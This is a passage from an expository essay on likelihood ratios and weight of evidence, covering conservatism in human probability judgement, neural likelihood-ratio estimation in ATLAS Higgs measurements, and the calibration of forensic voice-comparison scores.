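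Kira and colleagues estimated that the monkeys' errors in the relative weights of the shapes would by themselves have reduced the reward rate by only about 1%. Noise in the running total had a larger effect. *Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex* reports a later experiment in which two monkeys were trained with six coloured shapes. The red shapes' weights set the chance of a large reward at the red target, and the green shapes' weights set the chance at the green target, so the monkeys had two totals to track.

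### Chips from a bag

People should find this easier, since an experimenter can tell them the probabilities. In the standard experiment of the 1960s, one bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random, draws chips from it, and asks how likely it is that the bag is the mostly red one. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3, which adds 0.847 nats to the log odds, and each blue chip subtracts the same amount. Eight red chips and four blue ones leave a surplus of four red, which adds 4 × 0.847 = 3.39 nats and gives a probability of 0.97. Most people answer between 0.7 and 0.8.

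To measure the shortfall, we can divide the update a person made by the update the evidence warranted:

ratio = (log-odds after − log-odds before) / weight of evidence.

A ratio of 1 agrees with Bayes' rule, and psychologists call a person with a lower ratio conservative. An answer of 0.7 gives a ratio of 0.25, and 0.8 gives 0.41. A single red chip would be enough to justify an answer of 0.7. Researchers now measure language models' updates in much the same way.

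*Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) reported ratios from 0.15 to 0.76 for fifteen students. In a similar experiment, students gave answers between 0.80 and 0.90 when the correct probability was above 0.999. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) found that conservatism did not depend on the initial probabilities and decreased when each chip carried less evidence.

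One of the three main explanations psychologists have offered for this conservatism is that people may misperceive the evidence, treating a 70/30 bag as if it were closer to 50/50. Edwards found that his students' answers were roughly what Bayes' rule would give for bags split between 55/45 and 57/43. But this finding only redescribes the result, because shrinking every chip's weight by the same proportion has the same effect as shrinking the total. In a better test, people supplied their own probabilities for the evidence, and their answers were still conservative given those probabilities.

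People may instead understand each chip but combine the chips badly. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (2013, originally 1968), Edwards considered this probably the main cause. Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should. If people combine chips badly, they should do well with one chip and worse with many. Phillips and Edwards found evidence against this, since conservatism stayed constant as the data increased. Later experiments mostly support the explanation, with ratios that average about 0.7 after one chip and fall as the sample grows. But 0.7 is below 1, so some of the error seems to arise before people have anything to combine.

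The remaining explanation is that people believe the right thing but avoid extreme answers. If so, stating odds should help, because odds have no upper limit. To test this, Edwards had one group of five students divide 100 washers between two pegs to show their probabilities. A second group stated odds aloud, and a third set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds. The ratios were 0.15 to 0.31 with washers, 0.21 to 0.60 with spoken odds and 0.17 to 0.76 with the pointer. Phillips and Edwards also got the answers closest to Bayesian with a logarithmic scale. The form of the answer therefore accounts for part of the shortfall, but it is hard to say how much with small groups and overlapping ranges.

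Edwards also found that people *overreact* to very weak evidence, which none of the three explanations easily accounts for. Some people may not be updating log-odds at all. In sessions with 60/40 bags, seven of the ten students who gave odds reported the ratio of red to blue chips drawn. For eight reds and four blues, this gives odds of 2 and a probability of 0.67, whatever is in the bags. A ratio calculated from such an answer is a poor measure of how the person weighs a chip.

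Conservatism could also be a sensible habit carried over from ordinary life, where clues often repeat some of the same information. It is a mistake with the chips because the draws are conditionally independent.

### What choices reveal about beliefs

The monkeys made choices and the students stated probabilities. Many different beliefs can produce the same logistic curve, so a curve fitted to choices does not show beliefs directly.

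Let W be the correct weight of evidence for red in nats, k the ratio defined above, and m the person's log-odds before the evidence. Their belief afterwards is m + kW. Suppose they also have a preference for red, worth v nats, and that their choices are somewhat random, with T measuring how random. A simple model is

log-odds of choosing red = (m + v + kW) / T.

Fitting a logistic model to the choices gives a slope of k/T and a constant of (m + v)/T. Someone with k = 1 and T = 1 has a slope of 1, and so does someone with k = 0.3 and T = 0.3. If neither has a preference and both start from even odds, then after eight red chips and four blue ones, both would bet on the mostly red bag 97% of the time. But the first person believes the bag is mostly red with probability 0.97, and the second with probability only 0.73.

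The slope doesn't measure good judgement either. A monkey that knew the weights perfectly and wanted to drink as much as possible would choose red whenever the total was above zero. Its curve would be a vertical step, from which we couldn't tell how strong it thought the evidence was.

The constant is just as ambiguous. Someone who thinks red has a 60% chance of paying before seeing any evidence has m = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Someone who starts from even odds but gets 1.5 times as much for a correct red choice has v = ln 1.5 = 0.41, and would make the same choices as the first person.

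Comparisons between shapes are safer. If one shape's coefficient is twice another's, the subject gives it twice the weight, because T cancels in the ratio, provided that the randomness is the same throughout. Yang and Shadlen's regression is good evidence of how the monkeys ranked the shapes, but not of how many decibans of weight they gave each one.

Asking people for a probability avoids some of these problems. In the brain-imaging study *The parieto-occipital cortex is a candidate neural substrate for the human ability to approximate Bayesian inference*, people reported their beliefs on a slider. The study then looked for brain activity that tracked the log-odds of these reports, after controlling for expected reward and planned hand or eye movements.

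But people need an incentive to report the probabilities they believe. If the payment is proportional to the probability given to the correct bag, anyone who thinks one bag even slightly more likely earns most on average by giving that bag a probability of 1. Phillips and Edwards tried this payment and got the answers closest to Bayes' rule, but also considerable overestimation, so the incentive to exaggerate may have offset some of the conservatism. Logarithmic and quadratic payments both, in theory, reward people for stating what they believe, but the logarithmic payment produced less conservatism.

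Animals can't report probabilities, but an experimenter can change the stakes. A subject is equally likely to choose either target when m + v + kW = 0. Doubling the reward for red adds ln 2, or 0.69, to v, so the value of W at which this happens shifts by 0.69/k nats. The shift is 0.69 nats when k = 1 and 2.31 nats when k = 0.3, regardless of T. This assumes that the subject values a double reward exactly twice as much. Swapping the targets' positions separates a preference for looking left from an expectation that red will be rewarded.

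Kira and colleagues took the effect of each shape on firing from neural recordings, then adjusted the noise in that effect and the variability of the delay before the eye movement to fit the monkeys' choices and reaction times. In their model, each shape changed monkey E's firing less, relative to the noise, than monkey J's. Monkey E was still rewarded more often because it waited for more evidence.

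Logistic regression gave larger coefficients to shapes shown shortly before the choice than to earlier ones. Their model produces the same pattern without any forgetting, so it is misleading to read the coefficients as a sign that the monkeys forgot the early shapes. If a trial runs long, the early shapes probably moved the noisy total less than usual, since otherwise the monkey would have stopped sooner.

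## Training a classifier to estimate likelihood ratios in particle physics

Yang and Shadlen's monkeys learned the weights of shapes from rewards. Particle physicists train neural networks in a comparable way, on simulated collisions whose origin they know, and then use the networks to estimate the weight of evidence from each real collision. The ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, used this method to measure a rare way of producing the Higgs boson. Separate collisions are independent once the hypothesis fixes every relevant detail, so physicists can add their weights. The main danger is that small errors in the individual weights also add up.

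### Simulations that run in one direction

Physicists can simulate what a theory predicts. A program draws a collision at random, with the frequencies the theory implies. It then simulates how the outgoing quarks and gluons radiate and form composite particles, and tracks those particles through a model of the detector. The result is an event, a list of measurements in the same format as those from a real collision.

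Going from an observed event back to its probability is much harder, because countless hidden histories could have produced the same measurements. *Unbinning global LHC analyses* (2025) gives the probability as an integral over these histories:

p(x | θ) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z | θ) dz

θ stands for the theory's parameters, x for the measurements, and z for the particles that left the original collision. Theory supplies p(z | θ). The other factor, p(x | z), covers the radiation and detector effects between those particles and the measurements. The program can draw random examples of x from p(x | z), but it can't calculate how probable any particular x was.

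Physicists can't estimate the likelihood ratio by counting simulated events for every combination of measurements, just as doctors can't tabulate every combination of symptoms, because there are too many combinations. ATLAS described each event with 14 measurements. Ten bins for each would make 10¹⁴ cells, and ATLAS had only about 3.1 million simulated events to put in them. Most LHC analyses therefore reduce each event to one number and make a histogram of that number.

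### What the output of a classifier means

Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2015), in *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers*, proposed a way to keep all the measurements. They train a classifier to tell simulated events of one hypothesis from those of another, then work out the likelihood ratio from its output without calculating an event's probability under either hypothesis.

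Suppose that a fraction π of the training examples come from H and the rest from not-H. For each example the classifier outputs a number s between 0 and 1. Its penalty, called log loss, is −ln s if the example came from H and −ln(1 − s) if it didn't. Among examples with measurements x, the two kinds occur in the proportions π p(x | H) and (1 − π) p(x | not-H), so the average penalty at x is proportional to

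−π p(x | H) ln s − (1 − π) p(x | not-H) ln(1 − s).

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the best output:

s/(1 − s) = π p(x | H) / [(1 − π) p(x | not-H)].

Taking logarithms,

logit of s = ln[p(x | H)/p(x | not-H)] + ln[π/(1 − π)].

This is Bayes' rule with the training mix in place of the initial odds. Subtracting the log-odds of the training mix from the classifier's log-odds leaves the weight of evidence.

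For example, suppose a physicist trains a classifier on 10,000 signal events and 90,000 background events. A pattern of measurements appears in 2% of the signal events and 0.4% of the background events, so its likelihood ratio is 5 and its weight in favour of signal is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. In the training set, 200 signal events and 360 background events have the pattern, so the best output for them is 200/560, or 0.357, which has a logit of −0.59. Subtracting the log-odds of the training mix, ln(1/9) or −2.20, from this logit gives the weight of 1.61 nats.

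In the training set, an event with an output of 0.357 is probably background, but as evidence the event favours signal by a factor of 5. The physicist must make the correction for every event. If ten such events came from the same unknown source, the correct total would be +16.1 nats, but the uncorrected logits would sum to −5.9 because each one includes the log-odds of the training mix.

ATLAS scales its examples so that both classes have the same total weight, which makes the correction zero. Keeping the initial odds separate also lets researchers change them later without retraining. *Learning Astrophysical Uncertainties in Dark Matter Direct Detection with Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) does this for dark matter, where the simulations for one model of the galaxy's halo take several hundred hours of processor time.

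The derivation assumes a proper loss, one whose average is lowest when the classifier outputs the true probability. Log loss and squared error qualify. Absolute error doesn't, because it rewards extreme answers, as payments proportional to the stated probability did in the experiments with chips. *Neural Quasiprobabilistic Likelihood Ratio Estimation with Negatively Weighted Data* (2024) lists other losses that are minimized on average by the likelihood ratio itself. The classifier must also be flexible enough to represent the true log-odds, and a logistic regression without interaction terms often isn't. The classifier needs enough examples to learn the log-odds, and those examples must come from the distributions that H and not-H imply.

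### The weight of additional measurements

Suppose a physicist already has measurements x of an event and then obtains further measurements z. A classifier trained on z alone would give the stand-alone weight of z, which may repeat what x has already shown. To find what z adds, the physicist can train two classifiers on the same simulated events, giving one of them only x and the other both x and z. At their best,

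logit from x = W(H : x) + ln[π/(1 − π)]

logit from x and z = W(H : x & z) + ln[π/(1 − π)].

The training mix cancels in the difference between the logits. By the chain rule, this difference equals W(H : z | x), the conditional weight of z, which someone who already knows x should add to their log-odds.

We can check this with the two medical tests that might be copies. With nine healthy patients for every diseased one in the training set, one positive result gives a logit of 2.197 − 2.197 = 0, and two positive results give 2.744 − 2.197 = 0.547. The difference, 0.547 nats, is the weight of the second positive given the first. A classifier trained on the second test alone would give 2.197 after correction for its training mix. If the two classifiers have different training mixes, each logit needs its own correction before the subtraction.

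The difference contains the errors of both classifiers, which is a problem when z adds little evidence. If each logit has an independent random error of about 0.1 nats, the difference has an error of about 0.14 nats, which could exceed the conditional weight itself. Turing's theorem provides a test, since the exponential of the difference should average 1 among not-H events with a given x. *Data-Driven Estimation of Conditional Expectations, Application to Optimal Stopping and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that similar training can estimate a ratio of conditional probabilities directly.

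A classifier can also measure how much two pieces of evidence depend on each other. *Calibrating Bayesian Tension Statistics using Neural Ratio Estimation* (2024) trains one to distinguish pairs that occurred together from pairs whose members were drawn separately. With equal numbers of each kind, the classifier's logit approaches ln[P(A, B)/(P(A)P(B))], which is zero when A and B are independent. A researcher could train one such classifier on examples of H and another on examples of not-H. Subtracting the second logit from the first gives the correction to add to the sum of A's and B's stand-alone weights.

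### Repairing a score that only ranks events

Real classifiers never quite reach the best output, but Cranmer and colleagues proved that the likelihood ratio can still be recovered from the score if the score rises whenever the true ratio rises. All events with the same score then have the same ratio, so the score is sufficient for the same reason that the weight is.

The physicist can recover the likelihood ratio by counting how often each score occurs in fresh simulated events of each kind. Suppose a classifier trained on a balanced mix outputs about 0.98, a logit of 3.89 nats, for 1,500 of 10,000 signal events and 300 of 10,000 background events. That score is five times as frequent among signal events, so the likelihood ratio is 5, and the physicist replaces 3.89 with ln 5, or about 1.61 nats.

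If the ranking is wrong, events with different likelihood ratios share a score, and the count gives them all the same weight. That weight is correct given only the score, and Cranmer and colleagues point out that the inference then remains valid but may lose power. The repaired weight may be wrong given more information about the event, so subtracting one repaired logit from another does not necessarily give a conditional weight.

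They tested the method on artificial problems where they could calculate the exact likelihood. In one, they generated 500 events with five measurements each, with the two parameters set to 1 and −1. The exact likelihood peaked at 1.012 and −0.922, and the approximate one at 1.008 and −1.004.

### Off-shell Higgs bosons at ATLAS

Theory predicts that the Higgs boson's width, which reflects how quickly it decays, is 4.1 MeV. The detectors' resolution is 1.5 to 3 GeV, several hundred times too coarse to measure the width directly. But the rate at which Higgs bosons appear near their usual mass of 125 GeV depends on the width, while the rate of "off-shell" production at much higher masses doesn't. Comparing the two rates gives the width, provided that no unknown physics changes one without the other.

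The ATLAS Collaboration described its method in *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2024) and its result in *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production in the H\*→ZZ→4ℓ decay channel* (2024). Both papers appeared in a journal in 2025. ATLAS looked for Higgs bosons that decayed into two Z bosons and then into four electrons or muons, using collisions from the LHC's second run that it had already analysed with a histogram.

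No single score could capture all the evidence. Collisions can also produce two Z bosons without a Higgs boson, and the two routes interfere quantum mechanically, here mostly by cancelling. The signal strength μ is 0 if there are no off-shell Higgs bosons and 1 if the Standard Model of particle physics is right. The signal grows in proportion to μ and the interference in proportion to √μ, so the events that best distinguish μ = 0 from μ = 1 are different from those that best distinguish μ = 1 from μ = 2.

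ATLAS trained networks to compare each simulated process with a fixed reference sample, then combined the ratios with a formula:

p(x | μ)/p_ref(x) = [1/ν(μ)] × Σ fⱼ(μ) νⱼ pⱼ(x)/p_ref(x)

Here νⱼ is the number of events expected from process j when μ is 1, fⱼ(μ) describes how that process changes with μ, and ν(μ) is the expected total. This is Turing's average of factors, except that interference makes some of the coefficients negative. ATLAS takes the logarithm only after this averaging, then sums over all the events and includes a term for the number of events observed. The reference sample cancels when we compare two values of μ.

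Each network had five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, and ATLAS averaged 100 to 700 networks for each ratio. It divided the simulated events into ten parts so that no network scored events it had trained on. ATLAS first used a separate network to select the region with enough signal for reliable ratios. Outside that region, it only counted events by their number of jets, which are sprays of particles from quarks and gluons.

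| | Histogram | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected significance | 0.5σ | 1.3σ |
| Observed significance | 0.8σ | 2.5σ |
| Signal strength μ | 0.79 (+1.21, −0.77) | 0.87 (+0.75, −0.54) |

If there were no off-shell Higgs bosons, a result of 2.5σ or more would occur about 0.6% of the time, and one of 0.8σ or more about 21% of the time. The expected significances are a better guide to how much the method gained, because the observed 2.5σ includes some luck. If the Standard Model is right, only about 11% of such experiments would give a result this strong.

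The width measurement improved less. ATLAS combined the new four-lepton result with an existing analysis of decays into two charged leptons and two neutrinos, which raised the significance to 3.7σ. The new result replaces the old four-lepton one, because including both would count the same collisions twice. The combination gave a width of 4.3 MeV, with a 68% interval from 2.4 to 7.0 MeV, compared with 2.1 to 7.4 MeV for the earlier combination.

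In a simplified analysis of simulated data, the ATLAS methods paper traced the improvement to letting the score depend on the value of μ under test and to no longer grouping events into bins. A histogram whose score changed with μ approached the full method as the number of bins rose to 90.

ATLAS reports twice the log-likelihood ratio between the best-fitting μ and the value being tested. The log-likelihood ratio itself is not a weight of evidence in Good's sense, because ATLAS uses the same data to choose the best-fitting μ. The likelihood ratio against μ = 0 would average more than 1 even if μ were 0. ATLAS therefore used simulated experiments to set its significance thresholds. For μ = 0, 1σ required a log-likelihood difference of about 1.0 nats, and 2σ required 2.6 nats.

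### Small errors in many events

These thresholds leave little room for error. If every event's weight is 0.01 nats too high, the total over 1,000 events is 10 nats too high, which overstates the likelihood ratio by a factor of about 22,000. Independent random errors of 0.01 nats would typically add up to only about 0.3 nats. But a network's errors are not independent, because it makes similar errors on similar events. Averaging hundreds of networks reduces the errors that vary between networks but leaves any error they share.

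The error may also be large compared with the evidence. If the hypotheses are so similar that a typical event provides only 0.005 nats in favour of the true one, 1,000 events provide 5 nats, half the bias. But part of the error may cancel. If the networks overestimate p(x | μ)/p_ref(x) by the same factor for every μ, comparisons between values of μ are unaffected.

In a histogram analysis, by contrast, a poor classifier makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. The classifier only sorts events into bins, and the simulation determines how many events to expect in each. ATLAS could have corrected its classifier outputs with the method of Cranmer and colleagues, but decided against it because the correction can spoil other properties of the ratios.

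How accurate a learned log-ratio needs to be depends on its purpose. *SLICE* (2026) compared learned log-ratios with exact or numerically computed ones and found errors near zero for similar hypotheses and larger errors for hypotheses further apart. The confidence sequences (intervals that remain valid as data accumulate) were almost the same as with exact ratios. Any roughly correct score can reject a hypothesis that is clearly wrong, but adding one of the inaccurate log-ratios to the initial log-odds would still give the wrong probability.

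### Checking ratios that nobody can calculate

ATLAS couldn't compare its ratios with the true values, so it tested properties that correct ratios must have. By Turing's theorem, the ratio in favour of process A must average 1 across simulated events from process B. More generally, weighting each B event by its ratio must reproduce the distribution of A events for any measurement, including those the networks never received.

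ATLAS also trained a new classifier to distinguish reweighted events from genuine ones, and it failed. This is encouraging, though the new classifier might have been too weak. Cranmer and colleagues, who proposed the test, guard against this by checking that a classifier can tell the samples apart before the reweighting.

Next, ATLAS ran the whole analysis on simulated data with known signal strengths. The analysis recovered the right values over a wide range, even when ATLAS simulated the main background with a different program. To set its confidence intervals, ATLAS generated many artificial experiments and recorded how much the test statistic varied. This protects the intervals from biased ratios, provided the simulation is right. *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with wifi Ensembles* (2025) gives an example in which bias made intervals miss the true value too often,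 and subtracting an estimate of the bias largely fixed the problem.

Several papers from 2026 try to reduce the computing the method needs or improve its accuracy. According to *Hybrid Neural Simulation-Based Inference for Robust Applications and Limited-Budget Scenarios* (2026), a realistic analysis may need thousands of networks. The paper proposes, among other things, using networks to sort events into categories and then counting the events in each, which restores the robustness of a histogram. *Finite Asimov Sample Construction in Unbinned Neural Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) examines how random fluctuations shift the best-fitting value when a test dataset is built from a limited number of simulated events. *Sequential SBI for Resonance Searches at the LHC* (2026) uses the observed data to choose which parameter values to simulate next, which reduces the computing time used on hypotheses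 far from the answer.

### When the simulation differs from nature

A network can match the simulation perfectly and still give the wrong weights for real collisions. Suppose a pattern appears in 50% of signal events and 20% of simulated background events. A physicist wants to compare the hypothesis that 5% of events are signal with the hypothesis that none are. The pattern should appear in 21.5% of all events under the first hypothesis and 20% under the second. A perfectly trained classifier therefore adds 0.072 nats to the log-likelihood ratio in favor of the first hypothesis for each event with the pattern, and subtracts 0.019 nats for each event without it.

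Suppose there is no signal, but the pattern actually appears in 22% of background events. The weights then average +0.00115 nats, so the false evidence for a signal tends to grow as more data is collected, reaching about 11.5 nats after 10,000 events. With the correct background rate, the same events would on average give 5.5 nats against a signal.

ATLAS allows for such errors with 127 nuisance parameters, which are uncertain quantities such as the energy scale of jets. These uncertainties also make collisions dependent, just as the unknown loading made throws of the die dependent. ATLAS therefore fits the parameters to all the events together, with a penalty for moving away from values that other measurements support. ATLAS sets the rates of the main background from the data. The fit multiplied the simulated rate by 1.12 for events without jets, and by a further 0.85 for events with one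 jet, so the simulation alone would have been noticeably wrong.

Nuisance parameters help only if some setting of them makes the simulation match nature. In *Many Wrongs Make a Right*, Alvarez, Benevedes and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the remaining mismatch by combining several simulations that are wrong in different ways. They fit the mixture and the fraction of signal events to the data at the same time. One version averages the simulated probabilities. Another averages their logarithms, which can extrapolate further beyond the simulations because it allows negative coefficients of any size. The method substantially reduced the bias in a toy problem and in a more realistic study of Higgs boson pairs. However, both tests used simulated data instead of real collisions, and the team made the "wrong" simulations by distorting the true distributions. The method still needs some combination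 of the simulations to come close to nature.

Shared errors also limit how much evidence a second experiment can add. *Higgs CP studies and other Higgs properties at ATLAS and CMS* (2026) reports that CMS, another large detector at the LHC, obtained a width of 3.9 MeV (+2.7, −2.2) from Higgs decays into W bosons. CMS and ATLAS record separate collisions, but if both experiments rely on the same theoretical calculation, an error in it affects both results. Adding their log-likelihoods as if they were independent would then overstate the evidence.

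## Turning a forensic comparison score into a likelihood ratio

A forensic voice examiner typically has a short recording of an unknown caller, some recordings of a suspect, and a database of other people's speech, whereas particle physicists can simulate as many collisions as their computers allow. A program compares the caller with the suspect and outputs a similarity score. The examiner must report how strongly the score favours "same speaker" over "different speakers", as a weight that the court can add to the other evidence it already has.

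### From a score to a weight

According to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), the examiner should first define the competing hypotheses and check that both recordings contain enough comparable speech. The program then converts each recording into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and compares the two lists. An embedding mixes pitch, voice quality, timing and the characteristics of the phone line, so, as *CoLMbo-SV* (2026) points out, nobody can trace a score back to particular features of the voice.

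A score of 55 means little until the examiner knows the scores of other pairs of recordings. The examiner therefore runs the program on recordings of known speakers, comparing many pairs from the same person and many from different people. Suppose the same-speaker scores follow a bell curve with mean 60 and standard deviation 10, and the different-speaker scores follow one with mean 30 and the same standard deviation. At 55 the first curve is 20.1 times as high as the second, so the score has a weight of 3.0 nats in favour of "same speaker".

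Because the curves are equally wide, the weight is linear in the score, as it was for a blood measurement with equal variances:

log LR = −13.5 + 0.3 × score.

A score of 45, halfway between the means, has zero weight, and each further point adds 0.3 nats.

Real scores rarely follow such simple curves, so examiners usually fit log LR = a + b × score by logistic regression on the reference pairs. As with the physicists' classifiers, they must then subtract the log-odds of the training mix, which is often very unbalanced in voice comparison. A hundred speakers with two recordings each provide 100 same-speaker pairs and 19,800 different-speaker pairs, so the log-odds are ln(1/198), or −5.29. Without the correction, a score of 55 would seem to be ten-to-one evidence against "same speaker". *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) takes its prior odds from the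 number of training examples of each kind for the same reason.

### The weight of a reported weight

In voice comparison, the rule that a calibrated report carries exactly the weight it states becomes

ln [P(report of w | same speaker) / P(report of w | different speakers)] = w.

Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013) write in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* that "the LR of the LR is the LR", meaning that a calibrated system is ten times as likely to report an LR of 10 for a same-speaker pair as for a different-speaker pair. A fitted model may be wrong about how often each score occurs, so they judge calibration by counting the LRs reported for new pairs whose speakers are known.

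Suppose the examiner in the running example tests 10,000 new pairs of each kind. About 235 same-speaker pairs and 12 different-speaker pairs should receive a weight between 2.9 and 3.1 nats, a ratio of about 20. If 60 different-speaker pairs received such a weight instead, the likelihood ratio for a weight in that range would be only about 4.

Calibrated ratios also satisfy Turing's check on averages. The example matches his variance result too, since the weights for same-speaker pairs have mean 4.5 and variance 9, twice the mean.

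Researchers usually grade a system's ratios with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) describes as the established standard for evidence from behaviour such as speech and writing. For N_s same-speaker pairs and N_d different-speaker pairs, it is

Cllr = ½ × [(1/N_s) Σ log₂(1 + 1/LR) + (1/N_d) Σ log₂(1 + LR)],

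where the first sum runs over the same-speaker pairs and the second over the different-speaker pairs. Each term is the log loss, in bits, of someone who starts from even odds and believes the reported ratio. For example, a ratio of 20 would give this person a probability of 20/21 for "same speaker". If that is the truth, the cost is −log₂(20/21), or 0.07 bits.

| True source | Reported ratio | Cost (bits) |
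|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | 20 | 0.07 |
| Same speaker | 2 | 0.58 |
| Different speakers | 1/50 | 0.03 |
| Different speakers | 2 | 1.58 |

The average penalty is 0.33 for the same-speaker pairs and 0.81 for the different-speaker pairs, so Cllr is 0.57. The one misleading ratio receives a larger penalty than the other three combined. If the system had reported 1,000 for that pair instead of 2, Cllr would have been 2.66. Always reporting a ratio of 1 gives a Cllr of 1, so a system with a Cllr above 1 is worse than no system.

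Cllr penalises both poor ranking and weights of the wrong size. The running example has a Cllr of 0.24 with correct weights. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged but raises Cllr to 0.31. To separate the two faults, researchers calculate the lowest Cllr that any rescaling of the scores could achieve without changing their order. The difference between the actual Cllr and this minimum is the amount added by miscalibration.

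Van Leeuwen and Brümmer measured this gap on telephone speech. They fitted the calibration on 427,375 pairs from a 2008 evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute, and tested it on 10,007,900 pairs from the 2010 evaluation. The recordings ranged from five seconds of speech to one full side of a conversation, in 25 combinations of lengths. At the threshold where the two kinds of error were equally frequent, the error rate was between 2.9% and 26%, depending on the combination. With logistic regression, Cllr averaged 0.376, against a minimum of 0.370. Miscalibration therefore accounted for less than 2% of Cllr, and the system's limited ability to tell voices apart accounted for the rest.

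This is strong evidence that a calibration can carry over from one large collection of phone calls to a similar one. It provides little evidence about how the calibration would perform on a shouted threat recorded in a moving car, for which *The Voiceprint Fallacy* recommends validation under conditions close to those of the case. An average can also hide poor performance for some speakers. *CoLMbo-SV* cites research on a forensic system that performed well overall but had much worse Cllr values for a minority.

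### The reference population and the ISO standard

The weight also depends on which speakers the different-speaker scores come from. Suppose the caller and the suspect share a regional accent that one person in ten has. People with this accent sound more alike, so pairs of different speakers who both have it score 40 on average instead of 30. If the different-speaker scores come from these pairs, a score of 55 has a weight of only 1.0 nat, which is a likelihood ratio of 2.7.

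Both figures are correct, but the one to use depends on what the court already knows about the accent. A court that has heard nothing about it should add 3.0 nats. A court that has already counted the shared accent, at ln 10 or 2.3 nats, should add only the conditional weight of 1.0, for a total factor of 27. Adding 3.0 instead would count the accent twice and give a factor of 200. The examiner therefore needs to know what else the court will count in order to choose the right reference population.

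*Forensic sciences* (2025), part 4 of ISO 21043, is the International Organization for Standardization's standard on interpreting forensic evidence, published in June 2025. It requires examiners who use competing propositions to consider at least two. When they compare items, they must take into account how rare the observed properties, or the observed comparison scores, are in the relevant population. The standard therefore allows both approaches, which a note calls feature-based and score-based. Examiners must also allow for variation within a source, between sources and between repeated measurements.

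Numerical likelihood ratios are optional under ISO 21043. The standard lists likelihood ratios as one of four types of opinion, along with categorical opinions, explanations and estimations, and it lets examiners express an opinion in words. It requires methods to be suitable for their intended use, but only recommends that validation studies support them. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) advises examiners who want to conform to the standard and also calibrate and validate their methods under casework conditions.

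Verbal opinions need calibration too. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* describes a pair of face images for which most examiners chose "Strong Support for Same Person". The calculated likelihood ratio was about 27, but on the scale of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, "strong support" corresponds to ratios from 10,000 to 1,000,000. A court that relied on this scale would add at least 9.2 nats to the log-odds when the evidence justified adding 3.3.

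### More than two hypotheses

Voice cloning lets a computer generate a recording that sounds like the suspect, which neither the "same speaker" nor the "different speakers" hypothesis describes. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) studied how examiners dealt with synthetic speech, recruiting two of the three in the Czech Republic who routinely compare voices for criminal cases. One of them also processed twenty recordings with the usual software, which returns a ratio comparing only those two hypotheses.

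Suppose clones of the suspect score 55 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A score of 55 is then 1.13 times as probable for a clone as for the suspect. If the initial probabilities are 0.45 for the suspect, 0.45 for another person and 0.10 for a clone, the score changes them to 0.77, 0.04 and 0.19. An examiner who ignored clones and started from even odds would give the suspect a probability of 0.95.

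Three hypotheses need two log-ratios, and updating them as if they were unrelated causes errors. Paul-Gauthier Noé and colleagues showed in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* how to treat them together as a vector. With L₁, L₂ and L₃ for the probabilities of the evidence under the three hypotheses, one suitable pair of coordinates is

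ln(L₁/L₂)/√2 and ln(L₁L₂/L₃²)/√6.

The divisors put both coordinates on the same scale. Multiplying all three probabilities by the same constant changes neither coordinate, just as adding a constant to all of Field's inputs changed nothing.

For the score of 55, the coordinates are 2.12 and −1.33. The same formulas applied to the initial probabilities give 0 and 1.23. Adding the two vectors gives 2.12 and −0.10, which convert back to probabilities of 0.77, 0.04 and 0.19. Updating by Bayes' rule is therefore still addition. For two hypotheses, the vector reduces to the ordinary log-likelihood ratio, apart from a constant scale factor.

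Noé and colleagues extended the definition of calibration in the same way. A reported set of likelihoods is calibrated if the probabilities of receiving that report under each hypothesis are in the same proportions as the reported likelihoods. They also proved that if calibrated vectors are normally distributed under one hypothesis, they are normally distributed under all of them, with linked parameters. This generalises Turing's variance result. The third curve is harder for the voice examiner to find, because it requires reference recordings of clones made with software like the forger's.

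### The dispute over score-based ratios

A score discards most of the information in the recordings. Neumann and Ausdemore (2019), in *Defence Against the Modern Arts*, concluded that anyone who wants to report forensic evidence in a Bayesian way "cannot use score-based likelihood ratios". They considered several ways of building such ratios and had three main complaints.

The first is that a similarity score can ignore rarity. They give the example of a bloodstain that has the same blood type as the suspect. Suppose two random people have the same type a quarter of the time. Someone who hears only that the types match should multiply the odds that the blood is the suspect's by 4. If the shared type is O positive, which about 40% of people have, the full evidence multiplies the odds by only 2.5. If it is AB negative, which fewer than 1% have, the full evidence multiplies them by more than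 100.

They also argued that many score-based ratios are calculated for the wrong question. A court wants to know whether this particular suspect made the call, but reference scores from many people show only how pairs of recordings from the same person usually compare. Those scores won't describe a suspect whose voice varies unusually from day to day. In their simulations, ratios for "the same unknown source" tended to be larger than ratios for the specific suspect, and were sometimes above 1, favouring a common source, when the suspect-specific ratio was below 1.

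Their third complaint is incoherence, meaning that the answer depends on which suspect the examiner uses as the point of comparison. Suppose suspect A's pitch averages 100 Hz and suspect B's averages 130 Hz, each with a standard deviation of 10 Hz from call to call, and the caller's pitch is 80 Hz. The caller is 20 Hz from A's average, a distance more typical of B's calls than of A's, which favours B by a factor of 2.2. The caller is also 50 Hz from B's average, which favours A by a factor of about 18,000.

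Boonstra, Meester and Slooten (2024), in *Common or specific source, features or scores*, replied that these ratios differ because they use different information about the same hypotheses. In the pitch example, the distance from A and the distance from B are two pieces of evidence. Together they show that the caller's pitch is 80 Hz, which favours A by a factor of 36,000 whichever distance comes first. (Adding their stand-alone weights would give only 8,100, because the distances are not conditionally independent.)

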